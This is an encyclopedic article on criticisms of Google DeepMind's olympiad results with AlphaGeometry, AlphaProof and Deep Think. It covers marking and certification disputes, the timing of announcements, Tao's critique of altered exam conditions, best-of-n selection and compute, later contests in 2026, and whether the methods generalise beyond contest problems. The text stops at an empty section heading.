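# Criticisms of Google DeepMind's Mathematical Olympiad Results: AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and Deep Think

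## What Google announced and who marked it

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, announced three results between January 2024 and July 2025 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for pre-university students. The first covered only geometry, the second reached a silver-medal score, and the third reached a gold-medal score. Mathematicians praised many of the proofs, but some objected to comparing a machine's score with a teenager's, or doubted that the methods would carry over to research. In 2025 some of the contest's markers also complained about who had checked the AI companies' answers and how soon the companies announced their results.

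The IMO was first held in 1959. Each country sends up to six students, who sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts 4.5 hours. Every problem requires a written proof and is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The medal boundaries depend on each year's results. In 2025 the students sat the papers on 15 and 16 July on Australia's Sunshine Coast, and the boundaries were 35 points for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025). The International Mathematical Olympiad's official table, *Results*, lists 630 contestants from 110 countries and 72 gold medals, or about one for every nine contestants, though press reports usually gave 67 golds. Five students had perfect scores, Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) reported. The sixth problem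 was far harder than the rest. Three of the six British students scored exactly 35, with full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth, as did Google's system.

### The three results

Thang Luong, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, worked on all three projects in different roles. The paper on AlphaGeometry, the first geometry solver, appeared in *Nature* in January 2024. Luong is the last of its five authors, a place that usually goes to the senior researcher, but Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians* described the team as led by Trieu Trinh, the first author. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) lists Luong as leader of the work on AlphaGeometry 2 and of a side experiment in ordinary-language reasoning. Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta and Laurent Sartran led AlphaProof, which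 produced three of the four solutions that year. For the gold-medal score, the acknowledgements in Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) credit Luong with the overall technical direction and both men with the coordination. Criticism of the 2025 entry therefore applies to Luong's own project, while criticism of AlphaProof does not.

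AlphaGeometry joins a language model to a rule-based deduction program. The program derives what it can from the diagram, and if that doesn't complete the proof, the model proposes a new point or line. AlphaGeometry learned from synthetic (computer-generated) problems and proofs. AlphaGeometry 2 has a stronger language model, based on Google's Gemini, and a deduction program that is about a hundred times faster. On the 2024 geometry problem, it added one point, E, placed so that angle AEB was a right angle, which created the similar triangles needed for the proof.

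AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and learns by trial and reward which steps lead to a finished proof. During the contest, it kept training on its own variations of the problems until it found a full solution. Deep Think is a mode of the Gemini models that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them before it answers. An advanced version worked from the same problem statements as the students in 2025 and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

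| | AlphaGeometry | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | Deep Think (advanced version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | January 2024 | July 2024 | July 2025 |
| Test | 30 geometry problems from past IMOs | The six problems of IMO 2024 | The six problems of IMO 2025 |
| Result | 25 of 30 | 28 of 42 points | 35 of 42 points |
| Form of the problems | People translated them into the program's geometry language | People translated them into formal languages such as Lean | Official wording |
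| Time | Standard olympiad limit | 19 seconds for the geometry problem, up to three days for the others | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Help that Google disclosed | Selected problems that its language could express | Further training during the contest | A curated corpus of good solutions; general hints on IMO problems |
| Who checked the proofs | The deduction program | Two mathematicians, after the formal check | IMO coordinators |

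AlphaGeometry's score of 25 out of 30 excludes problems that the program's language could not express. Google DeepMind reported that the first version solved 53% of all IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, and that AlphaGeometry 2 solved 83%.

Luong said more about the 2025 entry a month later in an interview with Bao Lam (2025), *Vietnamese researcher at Google recounts 'four magical days'*. Bao Lam wrote in the introduction that the system had no access to the internet or external tools. Luong said that about 30 former mathematics competition medallists had worked with the team. Days before the contest, the team rebuilt part of the training method. The change needed so much computing power that Luong had to persuade three other large teams and senior leaders, including DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, to give it up. Google did not say how much computing power it used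 for that training or for the contest papers.

### The proofs of 2024

The silver-medal score caused little argument about marking. Google DeepMind had its solutions scored by Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner and former IMO gold medallist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the 2024 problem selection committee. They had little left to judge because Lean had already checked AlphaProof's steps. The open question was whether the formal statements matched the official ones.

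People did dispute the missing point. Gold began at 29 that year, and Google's systems scored 28. In *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a thread Jiang (2025) opened on the Lean community's forum, Ralph Furman argued that any student who solved the same four problems would have picked up at least one mark on the other two, so the result was morally a gold. Myers disagreed, writing that team leaders are good at asking for marks for vaguely relevant remarks, but that markers are good at refusing them.

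Furman has a better case on problem 5 than on problem 3, the other problem Google's systems failed to solve. Myers was speaking of problems 3 and 6, where partial credit is generally scarce. Problem 5 was a puzzle about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters. The olympiad coach Evan Chen, who helped to mark it, recalls in a blog post under his online name, vEnhance (2025), *IMO 2024 and 2025*, that the marking scheme gave one point for the idea behind the easier of two cases, and that most scripts earned 0, 1 or 7. A student with four full solutions had a realistic chance of a 29th point there. A system that submits either a complete formal proof or nothing has no such chance, so the 2024 score may slightly understate how the systems compared with a medallist in this respect.

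### Who may award 35 points

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to mark, since somebody has to decide whether a gap in the argument is harmless. At the IMO, this is done by coordinators, volunteer mathematicians who mark the scripts and agree the marks with the national team leaders. Chen says that before any scripts arrive, the coordinators for a problem solve it themselves and write a scheme that sets the marks for each kind of partial progress. Coordinators and leaders then read the scripts separately and meet. The leaders make the best honest case for their students, while the coordinators try to keep the standard uniform. In 2025 Chen marked problem 3, with about a hundred scripts at his table. The scheme was so strict that he several times called over the problem's captain to confirm this to a leader.

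In June 2025, before the contest, Myers said that for AI scripts to be marked properly, coordinators who had assessed students' work on the same problems should mark them, not the developers. He also said that if a system made many attempts, the system itself should choose which one to submit, rather than its developers. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, made much the same points in the thread and added that nobody knew which companies would enter and then keep quiet about a poor result. He wrote that he was nervous about "possible chaos" in July.

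On 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems under the students' time limits, without tools or internet access. Scientific American (2025) reported that the project came from a three-person team. OpenAI arranged its own marking. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and agreed unanimously on the scores, which totalled 35 points. Myers doubted that any of the 91 coordinators in Australia had taken part in the grading.

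Luong replied on the social network X the next day. He wrote that the IMO had an official marking guideline, which outsiders could not see, and that "no medal claim can be made" without an evaluation based on it. He added that with one point deducted, the result would be silver. Maginative (2025), a technology site that reproduced the post, took this to mean that OpenAI had lost a point. OpenAI's graders had deducted none, and the remark makes better sense as a hypothetical. The boundary for gold was exactly 35, so losing one point would have reduced either OpenAI's 35 or Google's own 35 to silver.

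Luong was right about the procedure, but how much it matters depends on the proofs. A marking scheme mainly determines the credit for incomplete work, and a complete and correct proof earns seven points under any scheme. OpenAI had published its proofs, so anyone with the training could check them for missing steps, though their style did not make this easy. One participant in the Lean thread found them so unreadable that the score would depend on how charitable the grader was. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis compared them to an informal talk by an inexperienced speaker who keeps muttering reassurances. Neither critic identified a mathematical error.

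### The timing

Myers reported from the closing party that the jury and coordinators generally felt it was "rude and inappropriate" to announce AI results so close to the contest, when attention should be on the students. The IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, had allowed him to share this. The coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. Myers said he did not speak for the IMO's board.

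Accounts differ on how long the IMO asked companies to wait before announcing their results. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reported that some people said a week and others said ten days. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that he had spoken to one IMO board member, who asked only that the company wait until after the award ceremony, and that it did. He also said that the IMO had earlier invited OpenAI to a version of the contest in Lean, which OpenAI declined, and had never offered one in ordinary language. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI's conduct, said that the companies that cooperated with the IMO had met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July.

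Google published its results on 21 July. In *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), Luong told Axios that the company had waited for certification out of respect for the students. Hassabis wrote that it now had permission to share its results. If so, Google broke no agreement, but it still published a week before Samin's date and well before the end of the week-long wait that the coordinators wanted. OpenAI had published about two days earlier.

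Luong told Bao Lam that Deep Think had finished on 14 July and that Google then held the result for a week, but that date cannot be right as printed. The students sat their papers on 15 and 16 July. Because of the time difference, the first paper began on 14 July in California and the second a day later, so at most half of the work could have been complete on the 14th.

### What the IMO confirmed

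Google based its claim to better standing than OpenAI on how its solutions were marked. Luong and Lockhart wrote that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" the solutions by the criteria they used for students. They quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed 35 points out of 42, "a gold medal score", and said the graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

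In a blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), an Australian who had helped to set and grade the problems called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", arguing that consulting a couple of individual coordinators is very different from marking through channels endorsed by everyone in charge of the problems and the coordination. The grader wrote that at the dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of an AI company had approached coordinators with laptops and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. The grader does not name the company but says it was not the one that had announced its result within an hour of the medals, which was OpenAI. Readers have taken it to be Google. That fits the certification Google announced two days later, though the IMO's closing-day statement, which a member posted in Jiang's thread, refers to several companies that had tested models privately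 at the event.

Dolinar's confirmation partly answers this. He vouched for the score as president of the IMO, which carries more weight than the private opinion of a couple of coordinators, and OpenAI had nothing comparable. But Google has described only the marking criteria, not the procedure, so it is unclear how many coordinators read each proof, whether they had the confidential marking schemes, and whether they compared notes as they do over students' scripts. The procedure probably made no difference to the marks for five complete proofs, for the same reason that it may not have changed OpenAI's, but the lack of detail about it does weaken the word "officially".

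In his closing-day statement, two days before Google's announcement, Dolinar said that "the IMO cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing, any human involvement, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. The IMO could confirm that a correct proof is valid, whoever or whatever produces it. Some coverage, such as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, therefore called both companies' medals unofficial. Dolinar's two statements are consistent, and Google accepted the limit in a note at the end of its post, which said that the IMO had found the submitted answers complete and correct but had not reviewed the system, processes or underlying model. The certificate covers the five proofs but not how Deep Think produced them, which is the subject of Terence Tao's well-known list of altered exam conditions.

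The grader wanted an arbiter outside the companies to set public rules for future tests. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reported that AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got the maximum score at the following year's olympiad, in Shanghai.

In March 2026, the Spanish newspaper El País returned to the 2025 dispute and quoted a coordinator who dismissed an AI system's answer to problem 5, without saying whose system it was. Several companies had models working on the problems during the week of the competition. Problem 5 is a two-player game whose rules depend on a number λ, and contestants must determine for which values each player can force a win. One player can do so when λ is above 1/√2, the other when it is below, and neither when it equals 1/√2. A full solution needs a strategy for each player and an argument for the boundary.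 Google's published proof received all seven points, so if the coordinator was rejecting a faulty argument, it was not that proof.

Luong replied to El País that Google had claimed a level equivalent to a gold medal, not a medal itself. Google's 2025 announcement supports this, since its headline refers to a "gold-medal standard" and its text to gold-medal level performance. But Wei's announcement for OpenAI had used nearly the same phrase, "gold medal-level performance", and Luong had objected that no medal claim was valid without the IMO's guideline. If the word "level" makes Google's claim modest enough, it does the same for OpenAI's, and the difference between the two results is then that the IMO confirmed Google's proofs were correct.

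## Whether the scores can be compared with students' scores

Students' IMO scores can be compared with one another because every contestant sits the exam under the same conditions. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, based a widely read Mastodon thread on this point in July 2025. He wrote that what an AI tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it gets, and with how its developers report the results. People tend to overlook this variation, he wrote, and think a task is either within current AI's reach or beyond it.

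### Tao's altered exam

Tao asked readers to imagine a national team leader who changes the rules. The leader might give the students several days for each question, or put them in a machine that speeds up time so that months of work fit into 4.5 hours. The leader might rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, hand out calculators, proof-checking software and textbooks, or let all six students work on the same problem and tell each other about their dead ends. The leader might also steer students towards promising approaches, submit only the best of the six scripts, or quietly withdraw the team if nobody has a satisfactory solution. The students would still have produced every proof, but Tao thought a team that might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these changed rules.

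He posted the thread on 19 July, after OpenAI announced its result and two days before Google did. In a later edit he said his comments were not specific to any single result. He also said he would not comment on self-reported scores if the developers had not disclosed their methods before the contest. He was therefore not judging Deep Think in the thread, although two of the seven changes, extra days and rewritten questions, match what Google had done in 2024.

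| Tao's change | Google in 2024 (AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry 2) | Google in 2025 (Deep Think) |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Present: up to three days | Absent by the clock; computing power undisclosed |
| Rewritten questions | Present: experts translated them | Absent: official wording |
| Tools, textbooks, internet | Present: Lean and a deduction program | Absent for internet and external tools; present in the form of a corpus of solutions |
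| Teamwork | Present in effect: AlphaProof learned from many attempts at variations | Present in effect: parallel lines of reasoning, then combined |
| Steering | Absent for the answers, which AlphaProof had to find | Present as general hints in the instructions |
| Choosing the best script | Present: Lean rejected failed attempts | Undisclosed |
| Silent withdrawal | Absent: Google published, with two problems unsolved | Absent: Google published, with one problem unsolved |

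Some of the 2025 entries weaken the comparison less than they seem to. The team leader in Tao's example intervenes while the students are working, whereas Google wrote its hints into the instructions beforehand, which is closer to what an olympiad coach does. The corpus of solutions is harder to judge. Students spend years studying old solutions, so it would be fair for Deep Think to have learned from the corpus in training. If it could look things up during the exam, that would be like letting a student bring in a textbook. Google wrote only that it had given the model "access" to the material, which could mean either.

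The last row can't settle Buzzard's worry about companies that enter and then don't publish their results. Google published its results in both years, but nothing would have obliged it to publish a bronze. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, no formal agreements or regulations governed how AI companies took part in 2025.

### Time and computing power

The complaint about time is a year older than Tao's thread. Eric Wieser (2024) announced the silver-medal score for the company in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum. Within minutes, Kevin Buzzard asked whether anyone could claim a silver medal after taking three days over one problem, and added that the students would have solved far more with three days too. Wieser answered that a medal probably had other requirements, such as being human and under 20, and that Google was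 25.

Buzzard was half joking, and he congratulated the team a few minutes later. But three days is 72 hours, 16 times as long as the session students get for three problems.

Buzzard cared more about whether AlphaProof had to find the answers itself. Three of the problems that Google's systems solved ask the contestant to find an answer as well as prove it, for example to determine all real numbers α with a certain property. Whoever translates such a problem into Lean could write the answer into the statement, leaving the system only the proof to find. Google left a blank for AlphaProof to fill, and took precautions against entries that would have changed the kind of statement to be proved. Buzzard wrote that if Google had supplied the answers, he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds". The human translation was a real departure from exam conditions, but it did not give away the solutions.

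Tao made a similar assessment that week. He called the result great work, but noted that it had taken "genuinely significant amounts of compute per problem" and human help with formalisation, the translation of problems into a language such as Lean. He did not think it was directly comparable with NuminaMath, a model that had recently won a prize for solving contest problems. NuminaMath was fully automatic and used orders of magnitude less computing, but the problems it solved were easier, at the level of regional contests, and had numerical answers.

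The proofs themselves showed signs of extensive searching. Floris van Doorn, another participant in Wieser's thread, noticed that AlphaProof's solution to problem 2 opened with an induction on the number 12. The entire argument was inside the first case of the induction, and the other case was trivial. Van Doorn wondered how much computing DeepMind had used on the problem. He also thought a student who wrote such a proof would probably get full marks, because IMO markers forgive odd material if the right material is also there.

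In 2025 Deep Think kept to the 4.5-hour limit and worked from the official wording of the problems. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought this made the gold much more impressive than the silver, and he was right that two of the most obvious objections no longer applied. But the time limit is a weak constraint for a computer, because a company can do more work in the same 4.5 hours by running more processors at once, which is what Tao's time machine represents. Google has not said how many processors it used.

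The company's own later measurements suggest that the unreported amount of computing matters. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Deep Think's score on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a test of olympiad-level proof problems, rose to as much as 90% as the company increased test-time compute, the computing used to answer the problems. The chart shows computing on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step along the axis multiplies the amount by the same factor. A version of Deep Think from January 2026 consistently did better than the other version on the chart, so the computing needed for a given score was also falling. But a single score reported without the amount of computing shows how Deep Think performed at only one, unknown level of it.

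### Choosing the best of several attempts

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, made a narrower objection in Scientific American. AI models often use a strategy called best-of-n, in which they write several solutions to a problem, grade them, and submit only the strongest. Riehl compared this to several students who work separately, then meet to choose the best solution and submit only that one. If contestants could do the same, she wrote, their scores would probably rise too.

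A calculation shows how much repeated attempts might raise scores. Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of solving any one problem in a single attempt. With one attempt at each, its chance of solving five problems is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If it makes six independent attempts at each problem, all six fail with probability 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so at least one succeeds about 88% of the time. If the model always identifies a correct proof when it has produced one, its chance of solving all five problems rises to 0.88⁵, or about 53%.

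The example assumes that attempts are independent and that the model always picks the right script when one exists. Both assumptions overstate the benefit of extra attempts. Attempts by one model are rarely independent, since a model that misses the key idea once will often miss it again. Choosing the right script is also hard. If the model picked it only 80% of the time when one existed, the 53% would fall to about 18%, and if it picked at random, the extra attempts would bring no benefit. In 2024 the choice was made by checking proofs in Lean, which rejects false steps. A system that writes in ordinary language has to judge its own proofs, a mathematical skill that students also need when they decide which of their drafts to hand in. Myers's condition that the system, not its developers, should make the choice is therefore important. Google did not disclose how many lines of reasoning Deep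 Think explored in parallel, or whether it ran the whole system more than once.

The best measured case is Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary Google model that was on sale before the contest. MathArena, which tests public models on new competitions, ran it on the 2025 problems and gave it about 13 of the 42 points, six short of a bronze medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* reports that Gemini, the top-scoring model, solved one problem when the best of four attempts counted. Evan Chen, writing as vEnhance, likewise says that public models could solve problem 3 consistently, though no other. Riehl's statement that Gemini and four other models had failed to produce a single completely correct solution is therefore too harsh.

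Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then ran the same model in a scaffold, a program that had Gemini write a solution, search it for errors under separate instructions, fix them, and repeat this until the proof had passed several checks. Huang and Yang, who checked the proofs themselves, reported correct solutions to five of the six problems, which would be worth 35 points. In the first version of their paper, the instructions for two of the problems also included a hint, to try induction on one and coordinates on the other. Any trained contestant would think of both techniques, but choosing the right one for each problem is part of the exam, so the hints were steering in Tao's sense. Huang and Yang later removed the hints and still reported five solutions.

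Riehl's objection explains less of this jump than one might expect, because MathArena had already let Gemini write 32 candidate solutions for each submission and choose among them, and it still scored only 13 points. Most of the improvement seems to have come from finding and fixing errors, which is closer to what a good student does in the last hour of the exam. The jump strongly supports Tao's broader claim, since changing the procedure around the same model raised its score from below bronze to the gold boundary.

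The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Tao's objections were valid but thought they changed little. He argued that running many copies of a model at once is something AI can also do in the real world, and is as fair as a person using many neurons. He did not object to a separate category for limited computing. He also reversed Tao's metaphor, arguing that 99.99% of high school students would almost always score zero even with nearly all of the advantages on Tao's list, excluding proof-checking software, internet searches and hints that give away the first mark. He thought the missing details mattered mainly for comparing AI models within a fairly narrow range of ability.

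Mowshowitz is right about what a prospective user would want to know, since someone who needs a proof has no reason to care, apart from the cost, whether it was the first attempt or the fortieth. But his point about ordinary students doesn't justify the comparison with medallists, because IMO contestants are already a tiny selection of the world's students, and the narrow band he mentions contains all the medals. Deep Think's 35 points show that it could produce five correct proofs of olympiad difficulty in 4.5 hours, which almost no teenager can do under any conditions, but not that it was as good as a student who scored 35 working alone with a pen.

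Evan Chen finds medal comparisons between people and computers more distracting than helpful, and advises readers to try the problems instead. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, points out that the exam's content varies so much that nobody can properly compare one year's AI models with the previous year's. The medal boundaries change with the exam. According to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), gold began at 29 points, silver at 23 and bronze at 16. Google's 35 points, the lowest gold score in 2025, would have been six points above the 2026 gold boundary.

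### The 2026 contest

The organisers of the 2026 IMO in Shanghai came closer to a controlled test. The news agency AFP reported in GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* that technology companies received the problems only after the students had sat the papers. The companies had to submit their solutions within a set time limit, though the article does not give its length. The Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, said that the rules prohibited any human intervention during testing and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. RedNote's dots-note-3.0 and Huawei's Celia each scored 42 out of 42, as did seven of the 666 students.

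RedNote and Huawei were the first companies to announce scores. Google was not among them, so there is no second official Google result to compare with its 35 points in 2025. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) describes dots-note-3.0 as the lightest model in its family, which makes the perfect score sound like the work of a small model alone. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (Jorick van Weelie, 2026) adds, from RedNote's own description, that the company built an internal program around a branch of the model. The program generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Van Weelie therefore warns against crediting the perfect score to the model that RedNote released to the public in August.

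The Shanghai rules addressed some of the items on Tao's list by banning human intervention and setting a time limit. If the organisers enforced the ban, it should also have stopped developers from picking the best script by hand. The rules evidently allowed tools, and allowed a system to revise its own work as often as time permitted. RedNote's account omits how much computing was used to achieve its score. The rules as described also would not have stopped a company from withholding a poor score, which would require a public list of entrants drawn up before the contest.

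By then many models could do as well without an official entry. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the six problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. The coding-tool company Cline tested Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, on the same problems and reported only 35 points in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), although it kept the best score from several attempts at each problem. The two results for Kimi K3 differ by the value of a whole problem, and differences in set-up, marking or luck could each explain the gap.

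Cline's headline is a good example of what Tao warned about. The company reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, had scored 30 points, one above the cutoff for gold. Cline picked the highest mark on each problem, so a single sitting might well have fallen short. AI models also did the marking, which matters when the margin is so small. The 12-cent price covers only the best run. Cline disclosed all of this in the article, but not in the title.

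Anthropic ran a test that answers Riehl's objection much better. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model Anthropic released that July, describes four independent solutions to each of the six problems, written without tools or a scaffold. A panel of three AI models, two of them Anthropic's own, judged all 24 to be correct. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance so that nobody could choose the best, and gave each seven points. The test departed slightly from a single sitting, because when an attempt ran out of space, Anthropic had the model try again with less deliberation, which produced one of the solutions. Even so, a model with a 30% chance per attempt would get 24 out of 24 less than once in a trillion tries. Selection may have contributed to the 2025 scores, but a strong model no longer needed it a year later.

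Tao told El País in 2026 that AI needs its own contest format. That year, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students, set one up. Its rules (IOAI, 2026) place AI models in a dedicated track, separate from the students' competition but with tasks of the same level.

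## Whether the methods work beyond contest problems

Even a fairly earned score on olympiad problems would not show that a system can do other mathematics. Critics doubted each of Google's three systems for a different reason, because the systems learned in different ways. AlphaGeometry works only in plane geometry. AlphaProof can attempt anything people can state in Lean, but it learned mostly from contest problems. Deep Think is a general model that reads ordinary language, though Google prepared it specially for the contest.

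### How AlphaGeometry learned

People have written very few geometry proofs in a form that a computer can check, so DeepMind generated its own. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how. A program builds a random figure one point at a time from simple instructions, such as taking the midpoint of a segment. The deduction program then works out every fact it can about the figure by applying geometric rules and solving equations for angles, ratios and lengths. It traces each fact back to the smallest set of points and steps needed to prove it.

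The tracing matters because a proof often needs points that don't appear in its conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, the proof that the line HA is perpendicular to BC uses two points, D and E, that aren't needed to draw either line. The program leaves D and E out of the problem and makes adding them part of the solution. A language model learns from millions of such examples to propose useful points for new problems.

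The team ran this process on 100,000 processors for three days and obtained 100 million different theorems, 9 million of which needed added points in their proofs. None of the 30 test problems was among them, so AlphaGeometry could not have memorised the answers. The team could generate more theorems with no practical limit, because random figures keep yielding true ones and nobody has to write or check them.

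Trinh and colleagues present AlphaGeometry's method as a general framework, but they say a field needs four things before it can use it: computer definitions of its objects, a way to generate random assumptions, a deduction program, and a way to trace that program's reasoning backwards. Plane geometry is unusually suitable because AlphaGeometry's language has only nine basic kinds of statement, such as that two lengths are equal or that four points lie on a circle, and the deduction program usually finds everything it can prove about a figure within seconds. A slower program could not have processed hundreds of millions of figures. Trinh and colleagues considered the formal definitions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, too undeveloped for the method. A company can therefore generate as many synthetic theorems as it likes, but only of the kinds that its formal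 language can express and its deduction program can prove.

### How much the language model added

AlphaGeometry's deduction program solved 14 of the 30 test problems on its own and 25 with the language model. When Trinh and colleagues gave the program hand-written rules for adding points instead, it solved only 18. They took the difference as evidence that the model had learned something people could not easily write down.

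Three months later, *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) narrowed the gap with a technique from the 1970s. Wu's method, named after the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations in the coordinates of its points, then uses algebra to check whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems, with 48 hours allowed for each. Sinha and colleagues used it to solve 15 on an ordinary laptop, 14 of them in under five seconds each. Running it alongside the deduction program brought the total to 21, not far below the 22.9 that an average silver medallist would have solved. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so together they solved 27.

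The combination of methods that Sinha and colleagues ran on a laptop is only partly classic, though they describe it that way. They took the deduction program from AlphaGeometry's code, including the algebraic part that DeepMind had added. The older program that DeepMind started from had solved only seven problems. Wu's method also doesn't produce a proof that a person can follow, as a contestant must. The result does show that 21 of the problems can be solved without machine learning.

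In December 2025, Duan, Liang and colleagues posed a more serious challenge in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. Instead of using a language model, their program added points to the figure at random, ran a deduction program, and tried other points if that failed. It solved 25 problems. A version called HAGeo, which used simple rules to favour special points, such as one where three lines meet, solved 28. HAGeo ran on a single 64-core machine without the graphics processors that language models normally need.

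| Solver | Language model | Solved, of 30 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, first test | No | 10 | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry's deduction program alone | No | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Wu's method, second test | No | 15 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Deduction program with hand-written rules | No | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Deduction program with Wu's method | No | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
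| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Faster deduction program with random points | No | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | Yes | 27 | Sinha and colleagues |
| HAGeo | No | 28 | Duan and colleagues |

Duan and colleagues' results don't show that AlphaGeometry's language model was no better than chance, because part of their gain came from a better deduction program. It was about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and could also handle two names for the same point, which some hard problems require. On 409 other olympiad problems, HAGeo solved 263 and AlphaGeometry 177 with roughly the same number of attempts. But matching the number of attempts meant running AlphaGeometry with a much smaller search than in its own paper, so 177 doesn't reflect its full strength.

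Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs, for the first problem of the 2020 IMO. The ninth step assumes, without justification earlier in the proof, that three points lie on one line. They therefore count 24 solutions. The error changes the score very little, but it shows that the deduction program's proofs are not guaranteed to be correct in the way that proofs checked by Lean are.

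AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) also tested it on every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, which they wrote as 50 tasks. It solved 42, against 40.9 for an average gold medallist. The deduction program solved 16 of the 50 on its own, so the language models and the search still made a large difference here.

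The team widened AlphaGeometry 2's scope by hand, adding new kinds of statement to its language for moving points and for sums of angles or lengths. This raised the share of past IMO geometry problems it could express from 66% to 88%. The remaining problems included solid geometry, inequalities and figures with a variable number of points. The system also failed on two problems it could express, from 2018 and 2023, which call for advanced techniques that its deduction program lacked. It is a very good geometry solver, but people had to decide what to add for each extension, so its scores are little evidence of how it would perform in the rest of mathematics.

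### AlphaProof and the combinatorics problems

AlphaProof uses Lean, a much wider language in which mathematicians have already written a large part of undergraduate mathematics. But it lacked problems to practise on. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, often with several versions of the same problem. Many translations were wrong, but each was still a definite statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. Whenever it succeeded, Lean checked the result and AlphaProof learned from the steps.

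For hard problems, AlphaProof then trained again on the problem itself and on hundreds of thousands of variants written by Gemini, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. This training took two to three days for each of the three problems it solved in 2024. On past IMO problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips. With training on variants, it solved 58.3%, using an average of 500 chip-days per problem.

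This extra training isn't specific to contests, because it needs only a formal statement to start from. The main training is easier to criticise because it started from existing competition problems, as Andy Jiang, a participant in Wieser's thread, pointed out. He thought this was easier than letting a system explore freely from Lean's library, but less likely to generalise. The best evidence against this view is that AlphaProof scored 56.1% on problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest that requires more advanced mathematics than the IMO. But the Putnam is also a contest, and AlphaProof had trained on problems from other years.

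AlphaProof's results also varied by subject within the olympiad. It solved 75.7% of past number theory problems and 72.6% of algebra problems, but only 20.3% of combinatorics problems. In 2024 it solved every algebra and number theory problem but neither of the two combinatorics problems. For one of these, the puzzle about the snail and the hidden monsters, Gemini had supplied hundreds of candidate answers, including the right one, but AlphaProof could not find a proof.

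Jiang was surprised, since a computer can count small cases by brute force and play thousands of games against itself. Wieser replied that playing a game can suggest a strategy but can't prove that it works unless the computer tries every possible reply. Another forum member, who had helped with the published solutions, added that people also find combinatorics very hard to write in Lean.

Figures from Hubert and colleagues support this. On a sample of past IMO problems, their translator produced a correct Lean statement at the first attempt for 81.3% of algebra problems but only 33.3% of combinatorics problems. AlphaProof therefore probably had far fewer realistic combinatorics problems to learn from. Bad translation can't have directly caused the two failures in 2024, because experts translated the contest problems by hand.

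### Whether contest techniques are enough for research

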